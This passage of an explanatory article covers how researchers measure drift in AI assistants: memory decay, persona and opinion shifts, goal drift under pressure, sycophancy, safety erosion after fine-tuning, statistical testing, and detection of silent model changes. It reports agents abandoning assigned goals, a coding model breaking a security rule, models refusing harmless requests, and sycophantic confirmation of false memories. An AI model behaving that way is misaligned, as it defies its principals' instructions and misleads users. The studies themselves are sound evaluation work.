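The follow-up also uses a different scale from the first article. Its ε is one thousandth, and its weights no longer have to add up to 1, so four channels with a weight of 1 each can reach a total of 39.87. In one of the paper's checks, a single channel scores 0.26 and two identical copies score 0.51, so testing the same item twice would double a memory's measured age.

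The high maximum makes poor recall look mild. In another example, four channels have recall values of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4. Their total penalty is 2.72, or 7% of the maximum, and Yaman Kayadibi describes this state as close to "perfect youth", although average recall is only 65%. Even if all four values were 0.5, the total would be only 10% of the maximum, because most of the increase in the penalty comes when recall is almost zero.

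The follow-up also proposes an alarm that compares scores three steps apart. It labels a rise of at least 0.2 "sustained wrongdoing", which could trigger a return to an earlier version of the system. It labels a fall of at least 0.2 "sustained goodness". The paper demonstrates the alarm on two made-up series, one rising steadily and one falling steadily, but doesn't test how often it would go off by mistake.

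### Why people want a single index

An alarm like this is one reason to want a single number. A company that runs thousands of assistants can't have someone study several curves for each one every day. With one score per assistant, software can sort the assistants and flag those that need attention. Yaman Kayadibi suggests using the score to monitor tutoring and customer-support systems, and to check whether an update has broken something.

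An index can also reveal a broad decline. If recall drops by 2 points on each of 30 kinds of fact, each drop may look unimportant on its own, but the average will show the overall decline.

The best argument for an index may be that people have to combine the measures anyway. A buyer who chooses between a memory system that loses facts and one that returns outdated facts is implicitly judging which failure is worse. An index with published weights makes that judgment explicit, so other people can dispute it.

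The trouble is that opposite changes can cancel out. Suppose the company behind the grocery assistant introduces a stricter rule for deleting old notes. The rule removes many outdated figures but also some that are still valid:

| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Facts retained | 90% | 70% |
| Changed facts answered with the current version | 70% | 90% |
| Index, equal weights | 80 | 80 |
| Index, 70% of the weight on retention | 84 | 76 |
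| Index, 70% of the weight on current versions | 76 | 84 |

With equal weights, the index doesn't change, although the assistant has lost more than a fifth of the facts it used to retain. The Artificial Age Score would also stay the same, since it would add up the same two penalties in both months. With other weights, the index would show the same assistant getting worse or better. The right weights depend on what users need, so the measurements alone can't determine them.

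The example is realistic, since the memory systems in AgingBench rank quite differently on different kinds of loss. A total also doesn't show what to fix, so an engineer who sees the index fall to 76 still has to check the separate figures to decide whether to change the deletion rule or the search. Dong and colleagues avoid this problem in SeqMem-Eval by reporting each measure separately.

### What a defensible index would need

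An index of age has to measure change, so it needs a starting point. The tester could ask the assistant the same kinds of questions after a week and after six months, and run a control with a short history to see how hard the later questions are. Vela and colleagues' error ratio for forecasting models has such a starting point, and a doubled error is easier to interpret than an age of 18.9.

The weights should reflect how often users need each kind of fact and how much harm an error does. If a missing budget means a minute of retyping for the user and an outdated one leads to $150 of overspending, outdated answers should get far more weight. These estimates are rough, so the tester should recalculate the index with other plausible weights. If two systems then switch ranks, the tester can't tell from the index which is better.

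Repetition should be reported in a separate column, because repeating a wrong answer doesn't correct it, and an assistant should give the same correct budget every time. The constants in the formula should also stay fixed, and adding test questions should not by itself raise the score.

Each component needs its own alarm, which goes off when that component falls below a set minimum, whatever the total is. In the grocery example, an alarm set at 80% for retained facts would have caught the new deletion rule in June, even though the index stayed at 80.

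Finally, the index has to predict something people care about, such as how many requests an assistant will get wrong in the following month. A fair test would compare the index with the plain miss rate across many assistants that fail in different ways. Yaman Kayadibi has not published such a test. In the ChatGPT experiment, the score could not have predicted anything better than the miss rate did, because it was the miss rate multiplied by 19.93.

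## Do a system's character, opinions and goals hold steady over long use?

There are no correct answers against which to check an assistant's tone, its opinions or how firmly it pursues a goal. Researchers therefore measure behavioral drift by comparing the system with its earlier answers, with a role or goal it was assigned, or with a copy that did not go through the same conversation.

### Asking a model about itself

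The simplest method is to repeat a questionnaire and subtract the scores. In *Stable Personas* (2026), Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues told seven models to play a person with high, moderate or low signs of ADHD. Each model then talked with a neutral partner for 18 turns. At three points, it filled in a self-report questionnaire scored from 0 to 36, and three language models rated the conversation so far on a matching observer scale.

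| Assigned level | Change in self-report, turn 6 to 18 | Change in observers' rating |
|---|---|---|
| High | +0.20 | −3.50 |
| Moderate | 0.00 | −2.40 |
| Low | +0.18 | +0.19 |

The models kept describing themselves as instructed while showing less of the behavior. A stable self-report is weak evidence of stable behavior, because a model can repeat the description it received. The two measures also disagreed in a separate experiment with single responses, where models with no role to play rated themselves 14.7 points on average, but observers rated them 2.2.

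To isolate the effect of a long conversation, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (*Persistent Personas?*, 2025) generated dialogues of more than 100 rounds, cut each one at ten points and asked the same test questions after every cut. They had seven models play eight fictional characters and compared them with the same models playing no character. As the dialogues went on, the models' personality scores moved away from the character's and toward those of the models without one. The models lost fidelity to the character faster in dialogues about practical tasks than in interviews about the character. One benefit was that they refused harmful requests more often as the characters faded.

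*SPASM* (2026) turns each answer into an embedding and computes its cosine distance to the answer the model gave before the conversation, instead of scoring the answers. Total drift is the area under the curve of these distances. A second set of answers from before the conversation would show how much of this drift is only rewording.

### Opinions after a debate

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, recorded a model's position on a question, had it debate another model or read a long text, and then repeated the question. They also gave it tasks in which choosing one tool over another implied a position. The score is the percentage of cases in which the position changed:

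| Model | Debate: stated position | Debate: action | Reading: stated position | Reading: action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 13.5 | 10.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 | 40.0 | 18.4 | 17.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 9.1 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 | 23.3 |

The debates covered moral dilemmas and safety, while the reading covered politics, so the two halves of the table are not directly comparable. The researchers also picked safety requests on which the two debating models disagreed, and such borderline cases are probably easier to shift than most. A survey of Claude 4 Sonnet's stated opinions would have missed much of the change in its behavior.

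Better arguments can justify a change of opinion, but they don't fully explain the changes Geng and colleagues found when they varied the method of persuasion. GPT-5 changed its stated position in 72.7% of cases when it received information and in 64.4% when its opponent relied on endorsements by prominent people. DeepSeek V3.1 changed more often in response to endorsements (42.2%) than to information (37.8%).

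### Goals under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether agents stick to a goal. An agent managed a simulated stock portfolio with the goal of either maximizing profits or minimizing carbon emissions, while news articles and emails argued for the other goal. If φ is the share of available money that the agent invests in stocks that fit its goal, then

goal drift = φ(without pressure) − φ(with pressure).

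A drop from 80% to 60% gives a drift of 0.2. The researchers counted negative results as zero before averaging over 20 pairs of runs, so random variation alone can register as drift. If the two runs in a pair differed only by chance, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average drift would be about 0.04.

The effects were much larger. Given a plain statement of the goal, the four models drifted by 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was to maximize profits and by 0.25 to 0.37 when it was to minimize emissions. A more forceful statement reduced the drift considerably.

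In another version, the agents first pursued a temporary goal and then had to return to their main one. They generally did worse at selling stocks they no longer needed than at buying the right new ones. To find out why, the researchers replaced the temporary phase with a single token repeated to the same length, and most of the drift disappeared. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with nonsense, drift increased with the number of examples. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their own past behavior, although most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant.

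Newer models resist direct pressure better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the profit test with models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All except the older GPT-4o-mini showed almost no drift over 30 steps. The researchers then had the newer models take over from a GPT-4o-mini agent that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued its drift, and only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently across versions of the trading test. The takeover test under pressure used a single GPT-4o-mini history, so a different history could give different results.

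Menon and colleagues also tested for the opposite problem, failing to switch goals when told to, by changing the goal in the agent's instructions partway through. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal. A score that measured only distance from the original goal would have rated them as perfectly stable.

Departing from instructions is also not always a moral failure. In a hospital simulation by the same researchers, the agent's goal was to put insured patients first, but it was pressured to treat the sickest first. The drift score counts every shift toward prioritizing the sickest patients as an error.

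In Saebo, Gibson and colleagues' *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026), agents worked through 12 programming requests under a fixed rule while comments in the code argued against it. The researchers also reversed each rule and ran both versions without the comments. When the rule required GPT-5 mini to skip a security check to save time and the comments argued for the check, the model broke the rule in all ten runs by the ninth request. It showed no comparable drift when the rule required the check and the comments argued for speed.

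In a test about storing passwords in code, two of the three models broke the rule more and more often even in the runs without comments, which put no pressure on them. Saebo and colleagues suspect that the models were failing to carry out the instruction, so the rise is not clear evidence of a change in goals.

### A direction inside the network

Behavior can also be tracked through hidden states. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, recorded the average hidden state of three models while they played up to 275 roles, such as a ghost or a consultant, and while they answered as their usual selves. The difference defines a direction:

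v = average state as the usual assistant − average state across the roles.

A reply's position is h · v / ‖v‖, where h is the model's average hidden state over the reply. A lower value means the model is further from its usual character.

Researchers ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four topics, with other models playing the users. The tested models stayed close to their usual character when helping with code or writing, but moved away from it in conversations about emotional problems or the nature of AI.

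This movement was mostly a response to the latest message. The content of that message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in a reply's position, but only 10% of the variation in how far the position had moved since the previous reply. A low position at turn 15 may therefore reflect the message at turn 15 more than the 14 turns before it. Ending every conversation with the same neutral request would show how much of the shift lasts.

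The position also had a moderate correlation, between 0.39 and 0.52 in size, with how often the model gave harmful answers on the next turn. Distance from the usual character is not harmful in itself, since "angel" and "demon" were about equally far away but "demon" led to more harmful answers. Lu and colleagues got stronger evidence by pushing the hidden states back whenever they fell below a set value, which cut harmful responses by almost 60% without lowering overall performance on four ability tests. They tested for harmful responses using prompts designed to make the model adopt a harmful character, not gradual drift. The direction may turn when the model is retrained, as Nabi found for another direction, so testers should recompute it for each version.

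Apparent drift can come from the test material. Tanner (2026), in *Measuring What Persists*, studied an agent called Ada, whose instructions give it a particular character. Ada began all 50 of its answers to a question about its identity with "I". After 155,000 tokens of filler text, it began with "This", as the model did without those instructions. Ada's answers to different questions also became more alike. But the filler was a single bureaucratic passage, repeated. When Tanner used varied text, the answers did not become measurably more alike up to 150,000 tokens. Tanner has not repeated the test of opening words with varied text.

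### Telling adaptation from drift

An assistant should change its answer when it has a good reason to. Myakala, Agrawal and Manche (2026), in *BeliefShift*, compare how models respond to sessions with and without new evidence. Their benchmark has 2,400 simulated histories of 10 to 50 sessions, covering health, politics, personal values and products. Human annotators rated the user's beliefs after each session on scales from −1 to +1, and seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had to estimate them. The Evidence Sensitivity Index is

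ESI = share of evidence sessions in which the estimate changes − share of no-evidence sessions in which it changes.

A change in a model's estimate counts only if it is larger than 0.15. A model that changes its estimate in 80% of sessions with evidence and 20% of sessions without evidence scores 0.6. When the models could retrieve earlier sessions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.63, GPT-4o scored 0.42 and the smallest model, LLaMA-3 8B, scored 0.19.

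These scores measure how well a model tracks a user's beliefs, not whether its own opinions are stable. The models estimated those beliefs from finished transcripts, so they had no chance to influence the user. The results therefore don't support Myakala and colleagues' conclusion that models are already shifting users' beliefs.

The Drift Coherence Score has a more basic problem, which is that it can reward drift and penalize accurate tracking. The score is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the change in the model's estimate and the true change in the user's belief, averaged over sessions without new evidence. If the user's belief stays the same, the similarity term is zero, so the model gets a perfect 1 however far its estimate moves. If the belief changes a little and the model follows it exactly, the score is about 0.

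Myakala and colleagues also report a trade-off in every model between following real changes and resisting drift, but their figures don't show this. Among six of the seven models, those better at one were mostly better at the other. GPT-4o is the exception, with the best score for following changes (0.83) and one of the lowest for resisting drift (0.61).

A clearer test would run several copies of one conversation and change a single thing in each. Suppose an assistant estimates in January that a $60 warehouse membership would save the household $40 a year, and advises against it:

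| What happens next | Estimated savings | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| The user shares receipts that put the savings at $90 | Should change | Should change |
| The user says that the shorter lines are worth $30 a year to them | Should stay at $40 | Should change |
| The user keeps insisting that the membership is worth it | Should stay at $40 | Should stay the same |
| The user chats about other things for just as long | Should stay at $40 | Should stay the same |

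The receipts are evidence, and only the user can judge how much shorter lines matter to them. Insistence and unrelated chat are not reasons to change the advice. The tester should report how often the assistant changed its advice when the change was justified, and separately how often it did so when the change was not. Subtracting one rate from the other would give a score of zero both to an assistant that never changed its advice and to one that always did.

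### When stored memories affect the wrong answers

*MemSyco-Bench* points out that in an assistant with external memory, a user's belief from an old session can affect a new answer without the user repeating it. *OP-Bench* (2026) also tests whether assistants confirm memories that don't exist, such as when a user wrongly claims to have mentioned a $700 grocery budget.

Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, gave 18 models short lists of facts about a user along with a question. In 200 cases, facts from one area of life had no place in an answer about another. In another 200, the list contained a belief or trait that should not have affected an objective answer. The remaining 100 questions required the stored facts, to catch models that simply ignored their memory. These are some of the failure rates in percent:

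| Model | Leakage into another area | Sycophancy | Failure to use needed facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 | 59 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 13 | 88 | 53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18 | 87.5 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5 | 100 | 4 |
| Median of all 18 | 53 | 97.8 | 16.5 |

The 97% in the paper's summary is the same sycophancy median, rounded down. Each model answered those questions three times, and one bad answer was enough to fail, so the 97% and the 53% measure how often at least one of three answers was bad, not the chance that a single answer is bad. If the three answers to each question are independent, a failure rate of 53% means that between 22% and 53% of individual answers were bad. For sycophancy, the range is 72% to 98%.

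The questions were also unusually hard, because Pulipaka and colleagues used a search program to find combinations of facts and questions that made models fail, then checked them on other models. The results show that the problem is widespread but don't measure how often it occurs in ordinary use.

Two controls confirm that the stored facts contributed. Replacing them with another user's facts cut leakage by a factor of 2 to 12, and removing them substantially reduced sycophancy. It is difficult to filter the facts without losing ones the system needs. At the strictest setting, admitting only facts similar enough to the question lowered leakage from 50% to zero and sycophancy from 88% to 14%, but raised failures to use needed facts from 20% to 97%.

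*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) shows the size of the effect better because it reports the increase over a baseline. Putting a matching user profile directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by an average of 7 percentage points. The effect was weaker in long contexts.

### Safety behavior after more fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, even when the new data is harmless. Testers usually measure this with the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model fulfills, before fine-tuning and after each round.

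*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) also uses VISAGE, a score for how far a model is from losing its safety behavior. The tester shifts the model's weights by random amounts in 100 directions, measures the attack success rate after each shift, subtracts each rate from 100% and averages the results. Alignment drift is the original model's VISAGE score minus the current model's.

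They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 3,000 harmless examples, chosen in three ways. An example's gradient shows how strongly it pushes the weights to change.

| Model | Attack success rate | VISAGE | Share of VISAGE retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 2.1% | 78.5 | 100% |
| Random examples | 12.7% | 57.0 | 73% |
| Examples with the largest gradients | 18.4% | 48.8 | 62% |
| Examples with medium gradients | 5.8% | 65.5 | 83% |

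The benefit also appeared when the researchers trained Qwen3-4B on four tasks in a row. The attack success rate was 16.6% in the baseline, 11.8% with randomly selected examples and 6.0% with medium-gradient ones.

A model that refuses everything would have an attack success rate of zero, so Luz de Araujo and colleagues included harmless requests that sound dangerous in their test, such as how to "kill" a Python program. In dialogues about the assigned character, the models refused more harmful requests over time, but also more harmless ones.

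### A stability index for agents

Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, proposes combining 12 measures into an Agent Stability Index:

ASI = 0.30C + 0.25T + 0.25I + 0.20B.

Each letter stands for the average of three measures that run from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfectly stable. C covers the consistency of responses, T covers the use of tools, and I covers coordination between agents. B covers the length of outputs, new kinds of error, and how often people have to step in. The first 20 interactions serve as the reference. An alarm goes off when the index stays below 0.75 for three consecutive windows of 50 interactions.

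The weights can hide serious failures. If the score for human intervention fell from 1 to 0 and nothing else changed, the index would drop only to 0.93. Even if all three measures in B fell to zero, the index would be 0.80, which would not trigger the alarm. A better way of working also counts as instability, because it differs from the first 20 interactions.

Rath reports a task success rate of 87.3% for stable systems and 50.6% for drifting ones, but these figures come from simulated workflows, not working agents, so they depend on what Rath built into the simulation. The drifting systems also needed more human intervention, but this result is partly circular because human intervention is one of the 12 measures of drift.

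### When the judge changes too

Many of these studies use a language model to grade the answers, and its grades can become less reliable as conversations get longer. In Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues' experiment, agreement among the three judge models fell from 0.83 at turn 6 to 0.69 at turn 18, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The judges' average ratings agreed closely with those of five psychologists, but that check used 20 short narratives and no long conversations. All three judges were among the seven models tested.

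Pulipaka and colleagues found that people and the automated judge ranked eight models similarly. This agreement supports the ranking, but the judge could still be too strict or too lenient with all eight.

If the judge itself changes between two tests, for instance because its provider updates it, a change in the score may have nothing to do with the system. To separate the two, the tester can keep the old answers and have the new judge grade them again:

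change in score = [new judge on new answers − new judge on old answers] + [new judge on old answers − old judge on old answers].

Suppose an assistant's answers score 80 in January and 70 in June, but June's judge gives the January answers 72. Then 8 points of the drop come from the change in the judge and 2 from the change in the assistant.

Where possible, testers can avoid using a model judge. Saebo and colleagues designed their rules so that a program could check the code for a particular setting or password, and found this more reliable than a model judge. For tone or character, which a program can't check as easily, an open-weight judge is safer than one available only through a company's service, because the tester can save a copy and use the same version every time.

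## How can a real change be told from noise?

An assistant's score can drop because a new judge grades more strictly, even if the answers stay the same. Several other things can affect a score when the assistant hasn't changed, and some can hide a real decline.

### Scores that move by themselves

Language models usually choose each token at random, in proportion to its probability. If an assistant is asked for a grocery budget and gives $400 a probability of 0.9, it will therefore name a different amount about one time in ten. A setting called temperature controls this randomness, and at zero the model always takes the most probable token.

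Even then, answers can vary. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) explains that servers process many users' requests in batches, and that the other requests in a batch slightly affect the computed probabilities. Successive requests may also go to different hardware. When the researchers repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the letter "x" over two weeks, the log-probabilities it returned fluctuated around their averages. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny fluctuation can change the answer.

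Training is random too, so two models trained on the same data with different random seeds will differ. A gap between two fine-tuned models may therefore come from the seeds instead of the data. To find out, the tester has to repeat the training with new seeds, because repeating the test on the same two models can't reveal this.

Changing the prompt or response format can also change scores. In *MOSS* (2026), which describes a system for monitoring search and recommendation results, such a change moved one judge's AUROC by about 0.04. The system records which judge graded each run because a provider can replace a commercial judge without notice.

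Test questions can also leak into training data. A later version may then have memorized the answers, which raises its score and can hide forgetting. To check for this, a tester can write new questions of the same kind and give both sets to both versions. If the newer version improves only on the old questions, a leak is likely.

### Pairing the answers

Suppose a tester gives the same 1,000 questions to an assistant's January and June versions:

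| | Right in June | Wrong in June |
|---|---|---|
| Right in January | 760 | 60 |
| Wrong in January | 40 | 140 |

Accuracy fell from 82% to 80%. A paired test looks only at the 100 questions whose result changed. If the assistant is no better or worse than before, these should split about evenly between losses and gains. The test statistic, known as McNemar's, is

z = (60 − 40) / √(60 + 40) = 2.0.

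Chance alone produces a value at least this far from zero about 5% of the time. Treating the two runs as independent samples gives a much weaker result:

z = 0.02 / √(0.82 × 0.18/1,000 + 0.80 × 0.20/1,000) = 1.1.

The unpaired formula gives a test statistic that chance would equal or exceed about a quarter of the time. The formula counts differences in difficulty between questions as noise, although both versions of the model answered the same questions. With this formula, it would take about 3,100 questions for the statistic to reach 2.0.

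Even the paired result is borderline. An exact calculation, which treats the 100 changed results as coin flips, gives a probability of 5.7% rather than just under 5%.

The paired test assumes that the questions are independent. If the 1,000 questions were 200 questions in five wordings each, and all five wordings of a question always gave the same result, there would be only 12 independent losses and 8 independent gains, and the statistic would drop to 0.9.

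The test also detects only net change, so equal losses and gains would give a z of zero. To interpret the 100 changed results, the tester needs to know how many would change if the January version took the test twice. The chance correction for multiple-choice tests addresses a similar problem, but running the same version twice measures this noise directly.

### Repeated baselines and controls

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) measures noise with a null test, which compares two independent samples of answers from the same unchanged model. The average difference should be zero, and the spread around zero shows how much apparent drift noise alone can produce.

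A test for change must also detect changes of known size. Kaplan fine-tuned two small models on medical advice and varied the share of it that was subtly harmful. The test reliably detected shifts of a few percentage points in the models' behavior. Most of the noise came from the models rather than the AI judge, so adding questions improved precision more than a better judge would have.

The experiment also showed how a test can miss a real change. With written reasoning switched on, Qwen3.5-9B behaved like a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of its training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its behavior got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. A tester who compares two versions has to use the same reasoning setting for both, and preferably compares them with reasoning on and with it off.

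A finding of "no change" also needs a margin of error. If 50 of 1,000 answers go from right to wrong and 50 go from wrong to right, the net change is zero, but the 95% margin is about 2 points in either direction. With five losses and five gains on 100 questions, the margin is about 6 points, so a small test can miss a substantial decline.

*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) proposes dividing the number of distinct answers by the number of runs as a simple baseline for open-ended answers. If five runs give two different answers, the result is 0.4. This measure counts reworded answers as different even when the meaning stays the same.

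A control helps separate changes in the assistant from changes in the test. The tester can keep an open-weight model on their own computer and send it the same questions through the same software each day. If the model's score drops along with the assistant's, the grader or the software is the likely cause. AgingBench uses a control run for a similar purpose.

### The cost of checking every day

A 5% risk of a false alarm may be acceptable for one test, but the chance of at least one false alarm grows quickly with the number of tests. A company that checks 20 measures every day at this level will average one false alarm a day, even if nothing changes.

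To get only one false alarm a year across 7,300 tests, the company would have to set the alarm threshold for each measure at a z of about 3.8. The 2-point drop in the example has a z of 2.0, so it would not set off the alarm. For a drop of that size to reach the threshold, the company would need about 3,600 questions per measure instead of 1,000.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues checked 189 commercial services every hour, for a combined total of almost 43 years. Testing each check at the 5% level would have produced roughly 19,000 false alarms. They flagged a change only if their measure rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and passed a fixed minimum. This strict rule avoids most false alarms but can miss small or gradual changes.

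### ChatGPT in March and June 2023

Most people use models that run on a company's servers. Their software sends requests to an endpoint, an address that stands for a particular model. The endpoint's name can stay the same while something behind it changes. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes "version drift", in which the provider delivers the same model differently, from "product drift", in which the provider replaces or removes the model.

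*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) drew wide attention to such changes by comparing the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the study's first release, GPT-4's accuracy at recognizing prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that every number in the test was prime. A model that always answers "prime" would score 100%, and one that always answers "not prime" would score zero, although neither can tell prime numbers from composite ones. Both would score 50% on an even mix of the two.

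The revised study tests composite numbers as well as primes, and GPT-4's accuracy falls from 84% to 51%. The drop is 33 points instead of the original 95, so testing only primes explains much of the original result but not all of it. Chen and colleagues attribute part of the remaining drop to GPT-4 becoming less likely to work through a problem step by step when asked. GPT-3.5 got much better at the same task.

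Narayanan and Kapoor also criticized the programming test, in which the share of GPT-4's answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. The June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, which stopped the code from running. This change matters to a company whose software runs the answers directly, but it is not evidence that GPT-4 had become worse at programming.

As a baseline, the study asked the same version the same questions again. According to Kaplan, it reports that the answers differed in 2.8% and 7.0% of cases. Random variation of that size cannot explain a 33-point drop. But two test dates cannot show when a change happened or whether it was gradual. *ChatLog* (2023) instead recorded ChatGPT's answers to the same questions every day or every month.

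### Comparing samples of text

A tester can detect a change in a hosted model without knowing any correct answers. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) collect two samples of responses to the same prompts, such as one from January and one from June, and test whether both could have come from the same model.

They measure how similar two texts are by counting the positions at which both have the same token. Their test statistic is

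average similarity within the old sample + average similarity within the new sample − 2 × average similarity between the samples.

Suppose two 50-token texts from the same sample match at 12 positions on average, while an old text and a new one match at 9. The statistic is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6, whereas an unchanged model would give about zero. To find out whether 6 is more than noise, the tester can shuffle the texts between the two samples many times and count how often the statistic reaches 6 or more.

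One test used 25 prompts and an average of ten texts for each. Its power, the probability of detecting a real change, had a median of 77.4%. The changes included hidden watermarks and quantization, which stores the weights with less precision to save money. The test was much weaker at detecting the mildest form of quantization.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models, at a cost of less than $1 per test, and found that 11 differed from the weights that Meta had published. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, only one or two of the 31 would appear to differ by chance. However, a difference does not prove that an endpoint's answers are worse.

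A tester with a copy of the original model can also use its probabilities. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test that ranks an endpoint's tokens among those the local copy would choose. If the endpoint runs the same model, the ranks should be evenly spread.

### Tracking probabilities and ties

Some endpoints return the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens, which contain more information than the text alone. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues send the letter "x", ask for a single token, and average each candidate token's log-probability over several requests. They then average the absolute differences between the old and new values and use the same kind of shuffling test.

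They compared how well three methods could tell 290 altered copies of five small models from the originals (an AUC of 0.5 is chance):

| Method | AUC | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparison of text samples | 0.670 | $146 |

The text comparison, Gao and colleagues' test, probably did worse here because many of the changes were tiny, some as small as one step of fine-tuning. The uncertainty ranges for log-probabilities and algebra overlap, so the clear advantage of log-probabilities is their lower cost.

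The method flagged 37 suspected changes in commercial endpoints. Of these, 34 were in open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same. None of OpenAI's 19 endpoints triggered an alarm. No provider confirmed a change, so the number of false alarms is unknown. The method also can't distinguish a change in weights from a change in hardware, and only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, returned log-probabilities.

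In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) detect changes in a model by finding prompts for which two tokens are tied as the most likely output. At a temperature of zero, the model gives one of the two on some requests and the other on the rest. Even a small change in the weights can break the tie, and the model then always gives the same token.

One prompt isn't enough, because if both tokens are equally likely, three answers from an unchanged model will all be the same a quarter of the time. The probability that this happens on all five prompts in the test is only about 0.1%. The method reached an AUC of 0.9 and cost $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The best alternative that also needed only text reached 0.88 and cost $67 a year.

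The researchers monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One was product drift under an unchanged name. It matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

Resellers that sit between the user and the model may substitute a different model. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) detect substitutions by asking a model many times to pick a letter, number or color, because models differ in which answers they give most often. A test with 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048 and detected most substitutions among 16 models. But it could also flag a reseller that had only changed a setting, such as the hidden instructions.

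### Distance in meaning

All of these methods can detect a change without showing whether it matters to users. Semantic output drift is meant to measure how much the meaning of an answer has changed. *Mechanistic Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning* (Lundstrom-Imanov, 2026) defines it as the cosine distance between the embeddings of the old and new answers to a prompt, much like the distance *SPASM* tracks within a conversation. To limit noise, Lundstrom-Imanov sets the temperature to zero, averages the embeddings of five runs and uses dated model versions where possible.

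The paper reports average drifts of 0.24 to 0.50 for ten commercial models after fine-tuning on mathematics and medicine. These figures are hard to rely on. The paper doesn't explain how an outside researcher could have fine-tuned all ten models, whose weights are private. It also gives no drift for an unchanged model, so a reader can't tell how much of the reported drift is noise. It doesn't report the measure's false-alarm rate, power or cost.

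Embedding distance can also miss small but important errors. "Your grocery budget is $400" and "Your grocery budget is $350" are likely to have close embeddings because the wording is nearly identical, while a correct answer in a different style may be further away.

A practical arrangement is to run a cheap test every hour and follow each alarm with a paired test on questions that have known answers. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues recommend using log-probabilities in this way. The paired test can show whether the change harmed the abilities it covers.

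### Regressions that users noticed first

Providers can see their own weights and servers, but they have also missed declines in quality. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, and three days later it began to withdraw it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that results looked good in the standard tests before release and in an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions with those of other users. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy.

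OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, and the A/B test also relied partly on these ratings. If people tend to approve of answers that agree with them, training on the ratings could make the model more sycophantic, and using them in the test could then make that change look like an improvement.

In August and September 2025, three server bugs made some of Claude's answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* reports that one bug sent 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers at first, and 16% in the worst hour. Users' complaints prompted the investigation, but the early ones were hard to tell from ordinary variation in feedback.

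An average over all requests can hide a bug that affects only a small share of them. Suppose a bug lowers accuracy from 80% to 40% on the requests it affects. If it affects 0.8% of requests, overall accuracy drops by only 0.3 points. If one answer in ten changes between runs even without the bug, a paired test would need about 77,000 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop. If the bug affects 16% of requests, the drop is 6.4 points, and a few hundred questions would be enough.

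The harm was also uneven, because a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one misrouted message. Testing each group of servers separately would have made the problem easier to find. Anthropic says that it relied too heavily on "noisy evaluations" and that Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, which hid the damage. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to examine.

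That autumn, users of OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, complained that it was getting worse, but the main product statistics showed nothing unusual. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the Codex team found several small causes rather than one large one. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and accuracy dropped when the software repeatedly summarized a long conversation. A bug in token selection, which affected less than 0.25% of sessions, made some answers switch languages partway through. The team found many of these problems after it began linking each complaint to the hardware that handled the request.

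The investigation missed another slowdown, which the developer John Zachary Fitch traced to a release from October 1, 2025. Codex was removing settings that other programs needed to run properly, and OpenAI fixed this only in January 2026, after Fitch reported the cause.

Claude Code got worse again in March and April 2026, this time because of three changes to the product. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* lists them:

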